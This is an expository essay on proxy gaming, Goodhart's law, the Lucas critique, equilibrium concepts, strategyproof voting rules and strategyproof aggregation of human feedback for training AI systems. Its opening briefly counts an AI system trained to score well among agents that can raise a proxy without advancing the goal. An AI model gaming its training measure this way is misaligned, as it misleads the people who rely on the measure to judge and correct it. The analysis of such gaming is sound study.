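# Proxy gaming and equilibrium reasoning in voting, incentives and delegation

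## Proxies, incentives and what an equilibrium is

Proxy gaming means raising a measured stand-in for a goal by methods that do not advance the goal. Suppose a school district wants children to learn and pays a teaching contractor according to the children's test scores. If the contractor obtains the questions in advance and drills the children on the answers, scores rise but the children know little more than before. The test score is the proxy. The district, which sets the rule, is the principal, or the designer when the discussion is about which rule to choose. The contractor is the agent, meaning anyone or anything that responds to the rule, such as an employee, a voter, a firm or an AI system trained to score well.

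Economists and voting theorists have a standard answer to gaming. Before adopting a rule, they work out how each agent would act under it, given that all the others are adjusting too, and they choose the rule whose predicted outcome they prefer. This is called equilibrium reasoning, because an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. How well it protects against gaming depends on the assumptions made about the agents, the designer and the goal.

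### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem came out of British monetary policy. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to controlling money and credit. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 conference paper. The Bank had been estimating demand-for-money equations, statistical relations that use incomes, prices and interest rates to predict how much money people and firms hold. In 1972 one of the Bank's researchers judged these equations accurate enough to guide policy.

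They did not stay accurate. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper of 1974, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, significantly underpredicted growth in eight of the ten. The equation for M1, the narrow measure, did much better, with two significant errors. Hacche attributed the failure of the M3 equation mainly to a change in how banks behaved. The reform had ended their agreements on interest rates and the ceilings on their lending, so they began to bid against one another for large deposits, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. The M3 equation had been fitted to customers' behaviour before this change.

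At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. A first-person account that circulates as an unsigned blog post, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. It also recalls that the breakdowns were worst for the very measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets. The British dates fit that recollection only loosely, because a change in banking rules upset the M3 equation before M3 became an official target. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the policy of the period, the chancellor Denis Healey announced a target for M3 in July 1976, a year after the Sydney remark. Goodhart (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, thought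 there was little justification for crediting him with having undermined monetarism.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar law from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, first presented in May 1974, Campbell (1976) held that the more officials rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. His claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law, since the work deteriorates along with the indicator. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Police forces under pressure to show a high share of solved crimes gave a burglar an easier sentence the more unsolved burglaries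 he confessed to, some of which he had probably not committed.

Most people know the law in a third wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. Strathern took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. This wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it claims too much. Davies objects in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections also remained a good guide for people trying to eliminate smallpox. Davies concludes that one should target the thing one cares about rather than quantities one merely believes to be connected with it. That is sound advice where the thing can be measured, but it doesn't eliminate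 gaming, as Davies grants, and the thermostat is an easy case partly because nobody gains by warming the sensor.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms that the slogan covers. They had both AI and public policy in mind.

The most basic they call regressional. A proxy equals the true value plus noise, and anyone who picks the highest scorers picks partly for luck. Let value and noise be independent and normally distributed. Then an option whose score lies some distance above the mean has an expected value that lies above the mean by only a fraction of that distance:

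variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of noise).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 3 above the mean is worth 1.5 above it on average. Changing incentives doesn't close this gap, because no one's behavior caused it. Better measurement narrows the gap, but some of it remains as long as there is any noise. Averaging two independent readings halves the variance of the noise, which raises the fraction to two thirds, so an option whose average reading is 3 above the mean is worth 2 above it on average.

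Extremal failure occurs when selecting for high scores leads to cases where the usual relation between the score and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge's readings may track storm damage well in ordinary weather but be too low in a hurricane, when the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits. In causal failure, the principal's own intervention breaks the relation. A planner who uses a table of wind speeds to site windmills can crowd so many into one area that they slow the wind, making a previously correct table wrong.

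The fourth mechanism, adversarial failure, requires a second party with its own aims. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid rat catchers for every rat tail they handed in. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms, as the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza recounts in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). Manheim and Garrabrant use a similar but less certain story about a bounty on cobras in India. They call it a cobra effect when the principal creates the motive by attaching a reward to the proxy. They distinguish this from cases in which the agent already wanted something and exploits the fact that the principal will select on the proxy. In both cases, the agent achieves its aim through one of the other three mechanisms.

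Only the adversarial kind requires another agent who responds. The other three can affect a decision-maker acting alone. A teacher who alters grades and then relies on them to judge what the class has learned has made a causal mistake, but a teacher who alters them because a ministry pays for good grades is gaming. The difference is easy to miss because both can produce the same grade book, but changing what the ministry pays for can fix only the gaming.

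However, candidates can respond to a selection rule without intending to. In the theory of runaway signalling that Braganza describes, peahens preferred large tails when these were still a useful sign of a fit male. Over generations, that preference enlarged the tails until the harm to fitness outweighed the advantage in mating. The peacocks weren't cheating, but the selection rule still changed the pool of candidates, which doesn't happen when the only problem is noise.

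Noise also does less damage. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that if a proxy consists of the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, pushing harder on the proxy still improves the goal on average, though the result is disappointing. Effort does harm only when there is a trade-off. The essay uses the old story of Soviet nail factories, which planners judged by the number of nails, so that a smaller mould gave them more nails but worse ones. While a factory has slack, it may be able to make more nails without making them worse. Once it can't improve one quality without giving up some of another, more nails means worse nails, and a long enough push leaves them worth less than if nobody had pushed. Readers' comments on the essay give a version with two variables. The goal is x + y, and x² + y² can be at most 2. The best point is x =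 y = 1, for a total of 2. A principal who can see only x drives it up to √2, which forces y to zero and lowers the total to about 1.41.

### Why past behaviour is a poor guide to a new rule

To design an incentive, the principal has to predict how people will behave under a rule that is not yet in force. Extrapolating from past behaviour is unreliable because the new rule can change how people behave, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters estimated equations for consumption, investment and prices from past data, then simulated different policies with the coefficients held fixed. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the coefficients. In his notation, the economy moves according to a function F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is its present state, x stands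 for policy and other outside influences, ε for chance and θ for the behavioural coefficients. Lucas replaced the forecasters' constant θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows roughly how large the error can be. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such a credit by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit against recessions means it to be temporary, and firms that know this hurry to invest while it lasts. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as switching on a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one, the ratio was about 4.5.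 He offered these figures as orders of magnitude.

Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives the Phillips curve as the classic case. Past data showed a link between inflation and unemployment, and some economists inferred that a government could lower unemployment by raising inflation. In Lucas's model, suppliers who see the price of their own goods rise can't tell whether demand for those goods has risen or all prices are going up. They discount the price rise by the same formula used to discount a noisy test score. If the two sources of price movement have equal variance, suppliers treat half of any surprise rise as a real improvement in their market and produce more. If the variance of the general price level triples, they treat only a quarter of it that way. Steady inflation that everyone expects doesn't change output, so the slope estimated from past data was a result of the old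 policy.

Ljungqvist describes the general fault as a failure to recognise that people's best decision rules vary with policy. A regularity observed under one policy therefore does not predict behaviour under another, and a designer has to judge a policy by the behaviour it would produce. The first-person account in *Goodhart's law* also treats this as the core of Goodhart's remark. It adds that authorities who have set a target have their own reasons to claim success and may ignore manipulation when they notice it, a point Lucas left out.

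Lucas did think that prediction was possible, but only if agents know the rule. When policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn of it slowly and respond unpredictably, but when it changes through rules that everyone has discussed and understood, an economist has some hope of forecasting the result. He concluded that policymakers who want to know how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". He added that this does not show that rules are better than discretion, only that rules are what economists can evaluate scientifically.

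### The basic equilibrium concepts in one example

Game theory offers a way to work out how people would behave under a rule that nobody has tried. The numbers in this school district example are invented. The district pays the contractor a bonus of 4 if scores rise. Teaching properly costs the contractor 3, and drilling the children on leaked questions costs 1; either will raise the scores. Real learning is worth 10 to the district. The district can spend 1 to retest the class on fresh questions. If the class has only been drilled, it fails the retest and the contractor loses the bonus.

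| | District does not retest | District retests |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor teaches | contractor 1, district 6 | contractor 1, district 5 |
| Contractor drills | contractor 3, district −4 | contractor −1, district −1 |

A best response is the action that gives a party the highest payoff, given the rule and what the others do. If the district never retests, the contractor's best response is to drill, which gives it 3 instead of the 1 it would get from teaching. If the district always retests, the contractor's best response is to teach. A dominant strategy is an action that is a best response whatever the others do, and neither party has one here. The contractor would have one if the district secured the questions so well that getting them cost the contractor 4. Drilling would then leave it with nothing even without a retest, so teaching would always be better.

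A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each is a best response to the rest. None of the four cells in the table is an equilibrium. If the contractor teaches, the district prefers to save the price of a retest, but without retests the contractor prefers to drill. If the contractor drills, the district prefers to retest, and the contractor then prefers to teach. The parties reach an equilibrium only by randomising. The district retests half the time, so the contractor averages 1 whether it drills or teaches. The contractor teaches three quarters of the time, so the district averages 3.5 whether it retests or not.

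Bayes-Nash equilibrium extends the idea to private information. Each party's plan is a best response on average, given the odds it assigns to what it cannot see. Suppose half of all contractors can get the questions for 1 and the other half only for 4, and the district knows these odds but not which kind it has hired. In equilibrium, contractors of the second kind always teach, those of the first kind teach half the time, and the district still retests half the time. Overall, three quarters of contractors teach, as before.

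So far neither side has moved first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party commits to a rule in advance, anticipating the others' best responses. Suppose the district binds itself to retest slightly more than half of all classes, chosen at random. The contractor's best response is then always to teach, and the district averages almost 5.5 instead of 3.5. If the district could see learning directly and pay the same bonus for it, it would need no retests and would get 6. Economists call this the first best. The second best, here about 5.5, is the best that any rule can achieve once agents respond. The district's gain over 3.5 depends on its commitment. Once the contractor has taught a class, retesting it wastes money, so the district will be tempted to skip the retest. A contractor who expects this will go back to drilling some of the time.

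### Five premises and two claims

The argument that equilibrium reasoning resists gaming generalises from cases like this one. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. Agents play best responses. The contractor compares the payoffs and takes the higher, as a voter does who backs a second choice to keep out a third.
2. The designer knows the agents' possible actions and payoffs. If leaked questions cost the contractor nothing, and the district believes they cost 1, then at a retest rate of one half drilling pays 2 on average against 1 for teaching. The contractor drills, and the district loses about 2.5 where it expected to gain 5.5.
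3. The designer can commit. A district that decides about each retest afterwards has not done so, and neither has the operator of a scoring system who retrains it after every round of responses.
4. The equilibrium that arises is the one the designer computed. Many games have several. Even in this one, at a retest rate of exactly one half the contractor is indifferent, and the theory does not settle what it will do.
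5. The designer's stated objective is the real goal. The example simply assumes that a class which passes the fresh test has learned something worth 10. If the retest rewards short-lived recall, it is one more proxy, and the contractor's best response is to teach for recall.

The first four premises support the modest claim that the response to a rule chosen this way does not undo it. The designer already accounted for that response when comparing rules, so it gives no reason to change the rule when it occurs. This does not show whether the result is good.

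The strong claim is that such a rule achieves the goal. It also needs the fifth premise, and even then it holds only in a qualified sense, since the district ends near 5.5 rather than at 6. Evidence that agents find a move the designer left out, or settle somewhere other than the computed equilibrium, counts against both claims. If everyone responds as the designer worked out and the goal still suffers, that counts against only the strong claim.

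## Why almost every voting rule can be gamed

Election officials cannot observe what voters want, so they count ballots, each of which is a proxy for one voter's preferences. A voter games the rule when she submits a ranking that differs from her true preferences because it leads to a winner she likes better.

The Borda count is easy to game. With three options, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

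| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five voters are honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A supporter reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A, if ties go to A |
| Two A supporters report A, C, B | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |

An A supporter already gives A the maximum of 2 points, so her lie helps A by taking a point from B, the only serious rival, and giving it to C, the option she likes least. But if all three A supporters do this and B's two supporters respond by ranking C first and A last, C wins with 7 points, although three of the five voters like it least.

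A single voter can game a vote without relying on a tie. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* gives an example with five voters and five options. In an honest Borda count, option c wins with 18 points, while a and b get 17 each. One voter who truly ranks a first and c second then moves c down to fourth place and b to last. Now a wins with 17 points, and b and c get 16 each.

Other familiar rules have the same weakness. Under plurality voting, each voter names one option. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) uses a stylised version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which 49 per cent of voters put Bush first, 40 per cent Gore and 11 per cent Nader. Bush wins if everyone votes honestly, but the Nader voters, who all prefer Gore to Bush, can elect Gore by voting for him. The Condorcet method elects the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority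 vote, but sometimes there is no such option. If three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In Bonanno's version, option a wins such cases by default. The voter who ranks b, c, a likes that result least, and she can make c the outright winner by moving it to the top of her ballot.

A rule is strategyproof if no voter ever gets a better result from a false ballot than from an honest one, whatever her preferences and whatever the others report. This is a stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium, where honesty only has to be a best response to what the others actually do. With a strategyproof rule, the designer doesn't have to know the voters' preferences or guess what they expect of one another, and voters don't have to spend effort predicting other ballots. Endriss adds that when everyone votes strategically and some people guess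 wrong, the ballots can end up very far from the electorate's true preferences.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost any strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's top-ranked option always wins. Their result applies to rules that pick exactly one winner for every possible combination of strict rankings, without using chance, when there are at least three options and each wins under some combination of ballots.

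The theorem's conditions matter. For example, a rule that elects A whatever the ballots contain is strategyproof and has no dictator, but B and C can never win under it. A rule is manipulable if even one voter can gain by lying in one situation, so the theorem does not imply that lying usually helps. Bonanno describes a three-voter plurality rule in which voter 1's favourite gets 1.5 points and the others' favourites get 1 each. Voter 1 can never gain by lying, but the other two sometimes can, so the rule is manipulable. The theorem does not establish how often real voters face such situations.

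Bonanno shows why the theorem holds with two voters, here called Ann and Bob, and options x, y and z. An option that both rank first must win. Suppose Ann reports the ranking x, y, z, from best to worst, and Bob reports y, z, x. The winner can't be z, because Ann could then get y, which she prefers, by ranking it first as Bob does. So the winner is x or y.

Suppose the winner is x, Bob's worst result. Bob would gain from any other ballot that changed the winner, so under a strategyproof rule x must win when Ann reports x, y, z, whatever Bob reports. x must also win when Ann reports x, z, y, since otherwise she would gain by switching to x, y, z. Ann therefore decides the election whenever she puts x first. Bonanno uses the same kind of reasoning to show that Ann also decides it when she puts y or z first. If y had won in the original disagreement, Bob would have been the dictator.

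Endriss gives a different proof that works for any number of voters. He shows that a strategyproof rule must keep the same winner whenever ballots change without reducing that winner's support against any other option. The slightly later Muller-Satterthwaite theorem implies that only dictatorships have this property when there are three or more options and each can win.

Allowing joint winners doesn't help much. Whether a voter can gain by lying then depends on how she compares sets of winners. An optimist judges a set by the member she likes best, and a pessimist by the member she likes least. Duggan and Schwartz proved that if there are at least three options, each can be the sole winner, and neither kind of voter can ever gain by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

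### Menus that a voter cannot change

A voter's menu is the set of results she can bring about by changing her own ballot while the others' ballots stay the same. In the argument about Ann and Bob, Bob's menu contains only one result once Ann has ranked x first. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each voter her favourite result from a menu that her own ballot cannot change. The idea goes back to the economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg in 1990, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for AI training.

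A voting rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each voter her favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on other people's ballots. If the rule does this, a lie can only get her something else from the same menu, which she likes no better. Conversely, suppose the rule is strategyproof, and let her menu be every outcome she could obtain with some ballot, given everyone else's. If an honest ballot gave her something worse than her favourite from that menu, she could gain by submitting a ballot that yields the favourite, which contradicts strategyproofness.

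The menu also shows where the Borda count goes wrong. The four voters other than the A supporter who lied give A 4 points, B 6 and C 2. If ties go to A, only one of her six possible rankings (A, C, B) elects A, and the other five elect B. Her menu is therefore A and B, and although she prefers A, her honest ranking elects B.

The principle is hard to satisfy because the same winner has to be every voter's favourite from her own menu. Under the conditions of the theorem, only a dictatorship satisfies it, by giving one voter the full menu and everyone else a menu with one option.

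### What the exceptions cost

With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a voter who switches to the option she likes less can only help it win. Bonanno lists all sixteen rules for two voters and two options, four of which always follow a unanimous vote. Two of those four are dictatorships. The other two elect a particular option unless both voters want the other, and neither voter can gain by lying. However, the two options still have to be chosen somehow. If the voters pick them in an earlier round, the whole procedure has three or more possible winners and the theorem applies again. If the pair is fixed in advance, everyone may dislike both.

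Another way to prevent gaming is to restrict which preferences voters can have. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as possible legal drinking ages, and each voter has an ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. These preferences are called single-peaked. If the number of voters is odd and they all have such preferences, picking the median of their reported ideal points is strategyproof.

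Suppose five voters have ideal points of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, which average 5.4. If the group adopts the mean, the voter at 9 can report 27 and get exactly 9. If it adopts the median, the result is 5, and he can't raise it by reporting a higher number. Reporting a number below 5 would lower the result, to as little as 3, so he can't do better than by reporting 9 honestly.

The median rule is safe from gaming only if preferences have this shape. Suppose the numbers are budgets for a bus service, and the voter at 9 thinks half a service is useless. If he can't have 9, he wants to spend as little as possible, so he gains by reporting 2, which brings the median down to 3. The result also doesn't depend on how much people care. If three voters mildly prefer 5 and two would suffer badly from anything below 8, the result is still 5.

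The remaining exception is random dictatorship, in which an official draws one voter by lot and that voter's first choice wins. A ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, and then it determines the winner, so nobody has a reason to lie. In the Borda example, A would win with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, among rules that mix voting with chance, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof method if there are at least three options, voters may have any preferences, and a unanimous first choice must win.

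This leaves the result to luck and also rules out compromise. If a hundred voters have a hundred different favourites but all share the same second choice, that option has no chance of winning, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite.

Even when a lie would help a voter, it can be hard to find. Under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate and passes those votes on, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every large case. Endriss calls the practical significance of such results debatable, particularly when they depend on there being many candidates. Limited information can also prevent gaming. The veto rule, in which each voter votes against one option, is strategyproof when voters know only who would win an honest election and not the totals, but an opinion poll with detailed figures would remove that protection.

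### Ratings that train an AI system

A kind of voting also shapes AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers typically fit a reward model, a program that scores outputs in place of a human judge, to these choices and then train the system to score well. When labellers disagree about how the system should behave, each has a possible reason to misstate a preference. The research described here covers what they could gain by doing so but doesn't measure how many try.

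*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two labellers judge outputs on two features, say clarity and detail, and labeller 1 cares only about clarity while labeller 2 cares only about detail. Output a scores ½ on each feature, and output b scores ¾ on clarity and 0 on detail. A method that maximises the labellers' total satisfaction picks a, by 1 to ¾, and labeller 1 gets ½. If she claims to dislike detail as strongly as she likes clarity, her reported value for a drops to 0. The method then picks b, by ¾ to ½, and her real satisfaction rises to ¾. Her lie resembles the one in the Borda count, since she gains by understating the value of the rival output.

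One strategic labeller can do far more harm than this. In another construction, all the labellers but one value a feature that output a has in abundance. The last labeller values a second feature, and output b has only a trace of it. Output b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody values. If the last labeller claims to value that third feature as strongly as the method allows, the method picks b. Total satisfaction falls from near its maximum to almost nothing, and the labeller who lied gains only the trace of the second feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, assuming it has unlimited data. It is a worst case in which the honest labellers' preferences are so mild that one person reporting at full strength slightly outweighs all of them together.

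A strategyproof method would stop the lie, but it can reduce welfare just as much as the lie does. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof turns each election into a training problem with one possible output for each candidate, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. A method that doesn't use randomness must then either follow one labeller or choose from a fixed pair of outputs.

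Following one labeller works badly when her favourite is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, while another output is worth almost 1 to all k labellers. Choosing between a fixed pair of outputs works badly when nobody values either. Lotteries over such methods are subject to the same bound, because the labellers may all have different favourites and share a second choice that the lottery rarely picks. With ten labellers, up to nine tenths of the achievable welfare can be lost even when everyone is honest. This counts against the strong claim that a rule chosen for its equilibrium achieves the goal. The modest claim still holds, because nobody's response undoes the rule.

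Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the bound by restricting the problem, much as assuming single-peaked preferences does in voting. Their method uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate how much weight she puts on each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and selects the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic weights within those margins. A labeller who exaggerates a weight achieves no more than the voter who reported 27 in the earlier vote on a number.

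The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, each labeller's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features. Second, the system must be able to have more or less of any feature without changing the others, so that the amount of each can be decided separately. This second assumption fails when features compete, as quantity and quality did in the nail factory once it had no slack. Third, each labeller's comparisons must be varied enough to reveal her weights for any behaviour the system might end up with.

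Even then, honesty is only approximately the best policy, because an estimation error can push a median weight across zero and reverse the answer for that feature. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). If constants, logarithms and the variety of the data are left aside, the loss of welfare is at most of the order of

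√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding labellers reduces the first term, because the median of many people's weights comes close to the average, but it increases the second. A developer who doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term steady.

### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues take people's preferences as already estimated and ask which rules for combining them are strategyproof. In their setting, a deployed model faces queries with two possible answers. For each query, let α be the list of differences between the two answers' features, and let p be the probability that the model gives the first answer. They define the model's impact as

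the average over queries of (p − ½) × α.

A person's welfare, relative to a model that tosses a coin, is the sum of the model's impacts on each feature, weighted by how much she cares about that feature. Welfare depends on the model's parameters in a more complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the attainable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that each impact inside it can be produced by a single model. A designer can therefore use a voting rule to choose an impact and then find one model that produces it.

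A rule is provably strategyproof if it settles each query by a vote in which extra support for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Such a rule applies the exception for two options to every query. Only the side a person takes on a query counts, so she can't gain by overstating how much she cares. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the first answer, majority rule always chooses it, while random dictatorship, which belongs to the same family, chooses it 60 per cent of the time.

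The 1/k bound came from cases where the system chooses one of many outputs, so a rule for pairs of answers doesn't contradict it. But Wojtowicz and colleagues show that even with pairs, random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare when a few people strongly prefer one answer and a large majority slightly prefers the other.

They also calculated the loss from using random dictatorship on four sets of real choices, with each person equally likely to be picked as the dictator. The majority margin in the table is the share of people on the larger side of a query minus the share on the smaller side, averaged over queries.

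| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | two patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | two answers from a language model | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | two groups in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more, and it was far from total. These percentages rest on the assumption that the recorded choices are honest, and they compare random dictatorship with the best result that honest choices would allow. They do not show how it compares with a manipulable rule once people begin to game it, or with a majority vote on each query, which is also strategyproof and might lose less.

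The usual statistical model in ordinary RLHF assumes that people choose their preferred answer more consistently the more strongly they prefer it, so the training treats consistency as strength of feeling. A labeller with a slight preference, who would honestly pick one kind of answer 60 per cent of the time, can gain influence by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always helps the labeller. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, and each labeller has the same share of the comparisons on every query, ordinary RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, so a developer would lose no expected welfare by switching to random dictatorship.

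Honest reports also don't protect everyone from harm. In the Community Alignment data, which cover 2,387 people, some people did worse than under a coin toss, whether the model maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or followed random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum for each person's welfare, which lowers the average somewhat. But their rule gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, which seems to create a new reason to overstate harm. They do not claim that the rule is strategyproof.

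Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume linear utilities, meaning that a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features. To test this, they added squared terms, so that each further kilometre or year of waiting could count for less than the one before. The richer model predicted choices better on both of their measures only in the kidney data. Assuming linear utilities when the richer model was true would have reduced welfare by at most 4 per cent in any of the four datasets. This suggests that leaving out the squared terms does little harm, but the test can't detect a feature that is missing from the list. The guarantees hold exactly only if training leaves the system's internal representation of the answers fixed and adjusts just the weights on it.

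## What elections produce when everyone votes strategically

Under almost every voting rule, some voter can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences. This doesn't determine who wins when everyone votes strategically, and the result may still be good. In an example by Jameson Quinn, an advocate of electoral reform, 100 voters choose among three candidates. The table shows how much each voter values each candidate, from 0 to 9.

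| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 36 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total value to all 100 | 423 | 685 | 417 |

B beats A by 85 votes to 15 and C by 75 to 25, which makes B the Condorcet winner. B also has by far the highest total value.

Under plurality voting, A can still win even though 60 of the 100 voters rank B first. Suppose the 51 voters who like C least all vote for A, and the other 49 vote for C. These ballots are a Nash equilibrium, because no single voter can get a better result by switching. If one of the 36 A voters who rank B first switches to B, A still wins by 50 to 49. If one of the 24 C voters who rank B first switches to B, A's lead over C grows.

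Honest voting is also an equilibrium. B then gets 60 votes, C 25 and A 15, and no single voter can change the result. A unanimous vote for C is an equilibrium too, even though 51 of the voters like C least. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, points out that any plurality result with one candidate three votes ahead is trivially a Nash equilibrium. He calls Nash equilibrium "a powerless tool" in most elections with many voters.

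The argument for equilibrium reasoning depends on voters reaching the equilibrium the designer computed. Here they can reach a different one without any voter making a mistake. A designer who chose plurality because the honest equilibrium elects B could get A instead, whose total value is 423 rather than B's 685.

### Expectations about close races

Nash equilibrium rules out few election outcomes because a voter who cannot change the result is indifferent among all her ballots. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) narrows the predictions with voting equilibrium, in which voters act on their preferences and on their perceptions of which pairs of candidates might be in contention, and those perceptions must be consistent with the result.

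This removes the unanimous vote for C, because a voter has no reason to vote for her least favorite candidate, whichever two she expects to be close. But A can still win. If everyone expects a close race between A and C, a vote for B looks wasted, so A beats C by 51 to 49 and the expectation proves correct. If they expect a close race between B and C instead, B wins by 75 to 25, and if they expect one between A and B, B wins by 85 to 15.

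The same thing happens in theory in nearly every three-candidate plurality election. Durand, Macé and Nunez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, state the general result, known as Duverger's law, that any pair of candidates can take all the votes in equilibrium. At least two of the three can therefore win, depending on which pair voters regard as serious. Myerson and Weber showed that voting equilibria always exist, but that the set of equilibria can vary a great deal with the voting system.

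Third candidates in real elections rarely lose all their support. Myatt (2007) explains this with a model in which voters have imprecise information about the candidates' popularity, so only some of them desert the weaker challenger. Myatt argues that this partial desertion fits election results better than the complete desertion that the earlier models predict.

### Equilibria that resist groups

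In a strong equilibrium, no individual or group of voters can change their ballots so that every one of them gains. A's victory is not a strong equilibrium, because if the 60 voters who rank B first all voted for B, B would win and all 60 would be better off. B's victory under honest voting is a strong equilibrium, because only 15 voters prefer A to B and only 25 prefer C to B, and neither group can outvote the 60 who rank B first.

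More generally, a majority that prefers another candidate to the plurality winner can elect that candidate by voting together. So only a candidate who loses no head-to-head contest can win in a strong equilibrium, and when majority preferences form a cycle, no strong equilibrium exists.

The 60 have to coordinate, which is difficult. If only the 36 who now vote for A switch to B, C wins with 49 votes to 36 for B and 15 for A. Those who switched then get a candidate worth 0 to them instead of one worth 8. The 24 who now vote for C run a smaller risk by switching, because their candidate is already losing. A strong equilibrium describes what voters could achieve if they could rely on each other's promises, but a secret ballot makes those promises hard to enforce.

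*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) used simulations to estimate how often honest voting is an equilibrium of this group-resistant kind under eight rules. The Hare method, the single transferable vote with one winner, did best. Borda and approval voting were among the most vulnerable. Plurality was the most vulnerable to "compromising", which is what the 36 do when they vote for A.

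Yet a rule that resists gaming can still elect the wrong candidate. Suppose 1,000 people vote honestly, and 490 rank Bush first, 321 Nader and 189 Gore. Gore would narrowly beat Bush head to head and would easily beat Nader. But the Hare method eliminates Gore first, 100 of his ballots pass to Bush, and Bush beats Nader by 590 to 410. How often a rule tempts people to vote strategically is therefore a separate question from who wins when they do. Approval voting tempts them often but, in theory at least, produces very good winners when they do.

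### Approval voting

Under approval voting, voters can vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it for local elections by popular vote in 2018, and St. Louis followed in 2020 with a version that adds a runoff between the top two.

Laslier worked out how a strategic voter should use such a ballot in a large electorate. In his model, each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so a tie for first place is always possible but very unlikely. The expected leader's most likely tie for first place is with the expected runner-up, and every other candidate's is with the leader. As the electorate grows, all other ties become negligible by comparison. The voter can ignore them, since a vote matters only in a tie or near-tie.

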